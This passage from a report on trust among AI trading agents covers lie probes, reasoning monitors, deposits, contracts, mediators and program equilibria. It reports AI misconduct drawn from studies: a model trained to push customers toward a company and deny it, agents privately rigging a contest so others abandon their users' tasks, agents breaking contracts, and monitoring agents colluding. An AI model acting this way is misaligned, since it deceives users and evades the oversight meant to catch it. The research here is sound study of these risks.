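A developer could avoid this problem by asking the seller directly, after each small order, whether it intends to deliver everything the buyer pays for. A seller planning to cheat would have to admit it or lie, and the developer could use the probe to check for the lie. The hidden-goal experiments suggest that this might work. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't try it on their working agents. The questions they added were all about what the agent had already done.

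This approach can't expose a seller that hasn't yet formed a plan. An opportunist could truthfully say during the small orders that it means to deliver, then change its mind when the $5,000 arrives. The undecided seller could truthfully say that it doesn't know what it will do.

Even a fixed habit of cheating may not show up until something triggers it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the lies when the model denied the goal to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but flagged only 2% of its answers when it gave the same denial to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense "believe" it has no such goal when talking to a free customer. A seller that cheats only on large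 orders might likewise show no sign of dishonesty while handling small ones.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can often read it. This reasoning sometimes includes a plan that the other agents cannot see. In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of a model had to convert the same program into different programming languages. Some Mythos 5 agents proposed a contest to decide which language to use. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", and privately called one proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". The other agents accepted the contest, lost, and gave up the task their users had set.

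A probe for lies might not have flagged that proposal, because the contest did measure performance. The agent's reasoning showed why it had chosen the proposal. Similarly, Fable 5 wrote that it aimed to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, but the competitor could not see this.

A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of fraud, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose 60% of sellers that plan to cheat write something that reveals it, and 1% of honest sellers write something similar. If the developer thinks a seller is 50% likely to be planning fraud, finding such a passage raises that to 98%, while finding none lowers it only to 29%.

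A planner might not write its plan down. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that models can do more and more without written reasoning, and filling small orders while waiting for a large one takes little thought. They also cite 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that training had accidentally put pressure on models' reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. As with the private plans that Shi and colleagues collected, the written reasoning also may not describe what produced the action.

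Probes could partly make up for these weaknesses, because they can work when the reasoning is missing. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning before testing the probes on the hidden-goal models. However, they had selected only lies that a monitor had also spotted in the reasoning, to make sure that the model knew it was lying, so it is less clear how well the probes would detect a lie when the model's reasoning contained nothing suspicious.

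The developer also has to act on what it finds. If it discovers on the day of the tenth small order that the seller plans to keep a future prepayment, it can stop the seller or warn the buyer. The buyer normally can't see the seller's reasoning or activations, so it depends on the developer, whose customer is the seller.

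## Which commitments and rules remove the gain from defecting?

A buyer who can't tell whether a seller plans to cheat can still trade safely if the seller wouldn't gain by cheating. In the trading example, the seller in round 10 gets 29 by delivering the large order and staying honest afterwards, and 60 by cheating. To keep the seller honest, the buyer has to remove that gain of 31.

### Deposits and smaller trades

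A deposit can remove the gain from defecting. The seller gives a third party a sum D before the trade and gets it back after delivering. If a cheat always loses the deposit, cheating earns 60 − D, so the seller does better to deliver when D is above 31. If a cheat loses it only half the time, cheating earns 60 − D/2 on average, so D must be above 62, which is more than the seller would make from the fraud.

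The third party may also punish honest sellers by mistake, for example when a parcel gets lost. If a cheat loses the deposit with probability p and an honest seller loses it with probability e, the deposit must be more than

31 ÷ (p − e)

With p at 50% and e at 10%, the required deposit is 77.5, and an honest seller would lose nearly 8 of it on average. If the third party can't tell fraud from accident at all, p equals e and no deposit is large enough.

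Lei and colleagues tested deposits in their simulated market of GPT-4o buyers and sellers. A seller could attach a "warrant" to a listing, a sum it would forfeit to a buyer who proved that the goods were worse than advertised. Buyers paid a fixed fee to make a challenge. Sellers deceived buyers less with warrants than with reputation alone, even under financial pressure. Reputation is weakest when a seller is about to leave, and the paper cites a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they leave. In the simulation, a challenge always revealed the true quality. A real market would need someone to inspect the goods, because a buyer who receives the forfeited money has a reason to complain falsely.

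The buyer can also split the large trade. If it orders a stake of 1 in each round and pays for the next part only after the previous one arrives, the seller can get 3 by cheating or 10 by continuing. Watson's rising stakes help a buyer find out what kind of seller it has, but splitting also works on a seller the buyer knows is selfish.

Splitting a trade delays part of it, and both sides discount the future, so a trade of 20 spread over twenty rounds is worth only 8.8 to each. But the buyer needs only five parts of 4. The seller would then get 13 by delivering the last part and 12 by cheating on it, and the trade would still be worth 16.4. Some things can't be split, such as a single machine or a login to the repair firm's customer records.

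### Escrow, contracts and mediators

Other arrangements change what each side can do or what it gains by doing it. They depend on different kinds of evidence and different enforcers, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | What someone must verify | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Deposit** | Whether the seller cheated | Whoever holds the deposit |
| **Split trade** | Whether each part arrived | The buyer, by refusing to pay for more |
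| **Escrow** | Whether the right goods arrived | Whoever holds the payment |
| **Contract** | Whether each side met the terms | A court, arbitrator or platform that can move money |
| **Mediator** | Whether the mediator follows its published plan | The mediator, by acting for both sides |
| **Readable programs** | Whether the code each side reads is the code that runs | The computer that runs it and whoever carries out the result |

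In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's $5,000 until the goods arrive. The seller isn't paid if it ships nothing, and it doesn't need its own money for a deposit. But the buyer can now cheat by taking the goods and denying that they came. A courier's record can show that a box arrived, but not what was in it.

A contract can make payments depend on what each side does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players accept a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. The table shows one player's payoff before and after the contract.

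| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, still 2 | 0, now 2 |
| **Player defects** | 3, now 1 | 1, still 1 |

The player now does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) prove more generally that if agents can choose from a wide enough range of binding payments, they do what is best for the group in every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats. The proof assumes that the agents can fully observe the game. If a repair firm can't see whether its supplier copied the customer records, it can't collect a payment for the copying.

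A mediator publishes a plan in advance and follows it to choose the moves of any player that delegates to it. In the same prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for yourself. If your partner doesn't, the mediator defects for you, which is what you would have done anyway. For the printer parts, a mediator could be a warehouse that holds the goods and the payment and swaps them. It would have to control both, because a mediator that only gives advice can't stop either side from cheating.

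### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs can commit in a way that people can't, by letting others read the instructions that determine what they will do. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two players who each submit a program to a shared computer, where each program can read the other before choosing a move. He proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

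With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so they cooperate in equilibrium even though they play only once. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. He points out that the computer only works out the moves, and someone else may have to carry them out. A seller's program could therefore choose "ship" while its owner never sends the parts.

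If programs must have identical code to cooperate, two cooperative programs that differ by one space would defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as "very brittle" and study programs that run each other to see what they do. Two programs that simply simulate each other can get stuck in an endless loop.

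Another approach uses mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without having the same code and never cooperate with a program that defects. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It may seem that two of these would wait for each other forever, but they cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. The argument goes roughly as follows:

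1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of this statement exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
3. Anyone can prove step 2 by reading the two programs.
4. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself.
5. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

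Language models can already judge fairly well whether a short program will cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. This tests whether a model can spot a program that starts well and defects later, although a program that waits until round eleven to defect would still count as cooperative. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' revealing names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

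The researchers also had Kimi K2 agents write programs for repeated games, and told some of them to deceive opponents through their code. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round, so it could respond to a trick after seeing it.

Nobody can read a large language model this way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. An agent that runs on one could instead write a short program for a particular trade and let the other side inspect it. The agent would then have to give up control of the payment and the goods, or it could later override the program.

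### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

Agents can also enforce agreements themselves by punishing those who break them. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the board game Diplomacy before language-model agents became common. Its agents exchanged formal proposals about the next turn rather than written messages. Each agent chose agreements by simulating what might happen under them and looking for a good balance between the two sides' gains.

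At first, the software made every agreement binding, and agents that negotiated won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. When agents could break their agreements, those that did so whenever it seemed profitable won two to three times as often as those that kept their word.

The researchers then added two kinds of defence. Some agents refused to negotiate again with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, spent the rest of the game trying to reduce the defector's chance of winning as well as improve their own. When sanctioning agents were in the majority, they won more often than agents that readily broke agreements.

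Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to choose the best time to break an agreement when playing against six sanctioning agents. It kept its agreements until it had a lot to gain and the others had become too weak to retaliate. In games where it broke an agreement, which lasted about 101 turns, it first did so on turn 82 on average. Overall, it kept 99.8% of its agreements.

This closely resembles the trading seller that waits for a large order, and it shows that an agent with a nearly perfect record can still have an exploitative strategy. The agent won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, but it might have won many of them anyway, because it chose to break agreements when its opponents were already weak. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

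Sanctions therefore removed most of the gain from cheating, but an agent that punishes a cheat by attacking it gives up moves that might have helped it win. The researchers warn that learning agents might stop punishing cheats for this reason, and that sanctions might not last without further support.

### How language models respond to these arrangements

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compare several arrangements by having six versions of recent and older language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four games in which each player gains by defecting. They told each model to maximise its own points. The table shows how far the average payoff moved from universal defection (0%) to universal cooperation (100%). The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned most.

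| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **New partners, with their records and their past partners' records** | 23% | not measured |
| **New partners, with only their own records** | 32% | not measured |
| **Same partner repeatedly** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best, especially for the more capable models. The older GPT-4o reached only 24% with mediators, partly because it often failed to delegate. The advantage of mediators over repeated play is less certain, since the margins of error are 8 and 14 percentage points.

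Cooperation fell from 59% to between 23% and 32% when models met a new partner each round. The models could see how their new partners had behaved, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. A good record therefore gained an agent little, so it had less reason to earn one. An exploiter can game reputation scores, as described earlier, and these results suggest that language models may not respond well even to accurate scores.

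The researchers prove that repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, so theory doesn't predict such large differences. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, and the models still have to settle on the better one. With contracts and mediators, each model proposed a plan and then all of them voted, so one good proposal was often all they needed to cooperate.

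The models had more trouble writing contracts for the trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. This game is the most like prepaying for printer parts. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also finds that language-model agents do poorly when the two sides are in unequal positions.

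In *CoopEval*, the software always carried out the contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that nobody enforced. Pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract, then made payments and deliveries over several weeks. In 16% to 90% of episodes, agents cheated partners that kept to the contract. When the researchers told the agents not to cheat, or gave them institutional reasons not to, the figure fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the agents also earned significantly less. Agents evidently often sign an agreement and then break it, so the success of contracts in *CoopEval* depends on enforcement.

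### Gaps in the contract

Even an enforceable contract can't cover everything. An agreement to supply and install printer parts may set the price and date but not cover the customer records that the installer can see. Events can also make the terms impossible to meet. The catering contracts were exposed to changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. In one very uncertain setting, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides. The agents added terms for what to do if something went wrong only when the researchers prompted them.

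A partner can also exploit a contract by demanding to change it. For example, after a repair firm rebuilds its workshop around one supplier's parts, the supplier may insist on a higher price. Economists call this "hold-up". One possible protection is an option, which gives one side the right to trade on terms fixed in advance. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested an option that the two sides could renegotiate. In an earlier experiment, this option had encouraged people to invest, but it did not protect the investor when both sides were language-model agents.

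A buyer can partly deal with these gaps by limiting what the seller can reach, for instance by locking the customer records away during the installation. It can also require a deposit that covers any harm an arbitrator thinks the seller caused, whether or not the contract mentions that harm. This gives the arbitrator more power, so it matters more whether the buyer can trust the arbitrator.

### New identities and captured enforcers

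An agent may not care about losing its reputation if it can start again under a new name. Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose", and that people can copy or repurpose an agent at will. If the seller in the trading example can cheat in round 10 and find a new buyer in round 11, it gets 60 from the fraud and keeps later business worth 9. Its total is 69, compared with 29 if it stays honest.

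A deposit still works here because the seller pays it before the trade, but it must now be more than 40 instead of 31. Repeated trade and sanctions lose most of their deterrent effect. A market could restore some of that effect by tying every account to a person or company that must pay for the losses its agents cause.

The enforcer may also be dishonest. A seller that wants to keep the 60 would pay an arbitrator up to 31 to rule in its favour. If three arbitrators decide by majority, the seller has to bribe two and can offer each no more than 15.5. This protection is weaker if the arbitrators are copies of one model, because an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

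An escrow company can itself exploit its customers, by handling small sums honestly until they trust it with large ones and then stealing those. Traders could instead use a program that releases the money automatically. A program can't be bribed, but it can act only on the information it receives. If a courier's delivery scan triggers the payment, a seller can ship a box of scrap instead of the goods and still get paid.

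### Punishing honest mistakes

Harsh punishment can end good relationships by accident. If honest sellers lose 2% of their parcels and buyers permanently leave a seller after one missing order, half of the honest relationships will end within 35 orders. Language models may also punish harshly. In the reputation games in *CoopEval*, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round.

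A milder punishment is enough for small orders. If the buyer stops trading for three rounds and then returns, a seller that cheats on a stake of 1 gets about 9.6 in total, compared with 10 for staying honest. But the same pause would not deter cheating on the order of 20, which would earn the seller about 66.6. A buyer can therefore forgive missing small orders after a pause and ask for a deposit on large ones.

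Another answer is to judge sellers by what they tried to do. Sajja and colleagues treat a seller as keeping to a contract if its plan would very probably have met the terms, even if bad luck made it fail. This is fairer than judging by the result, but a real buyer would see only the missing delivery, and a dishonest seller could blame bad luck every time. The buyer could ask for evidence, such as a courier's receipt, before deciding whether to punish the seller.

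### When the commitment serves the exploiter

An agent can use a commitment to get its way, as one did when Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents held a contest to settle their conflict over programming languages. The agent working in Rust proposed a performance test that the others could verify, but it had already predicted that Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it called the contest "my honest best path to a legitimate cutover".

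The losing agents honored the agreement and gave up their users' tasks, although without it they could have kept resisting. Because the commitment worked as intended, the choice of test mattered a great deal.

This arguably meets the three conditions for an exploitative plan. The contest offered the others a way to end the conflict, by agreeing they risked losing the task, and the Rust agent proposed it partly because it expected to win. The case is less clear than fraud, because performance is a reasonable way to choose a language and the users might have picked the same test. It would have been fairer to let the users, or someone who didn't care which language won, choose the test.

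Readable programs can also lock in an unfair result. Tennenholtz proves that they can support any feasible outcome that leaves each player with at least what it could secure by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one player could submit a program that defects 60% of the time if the other player's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. The other player then averages 1.2 by always cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else, while the first player averages 4.2 if the other cooperates. Neither player deceives the other, but whoever commits first can take most of the gain.

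Some commitments benefit everyone who makes them at the expense of outsiders. For example, if every shop promises to match any competitor's price, none can win customers by cutting its own. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that such promises, which seem to favor customers, can make the price a monopolist would charge the best choice for every seller.

The same problem arises when developers use AI agents to check each other's work. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as collusion between two agents that should be reporting each other. When the researchers let each program learn more about the other, the programs cooperated more. They suggest that developers may need to control what agents can learn about each other. But two traders could use the same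 information to rule out fraud between them, so whether to provide it depends on whom the agents' cooperation would harm.
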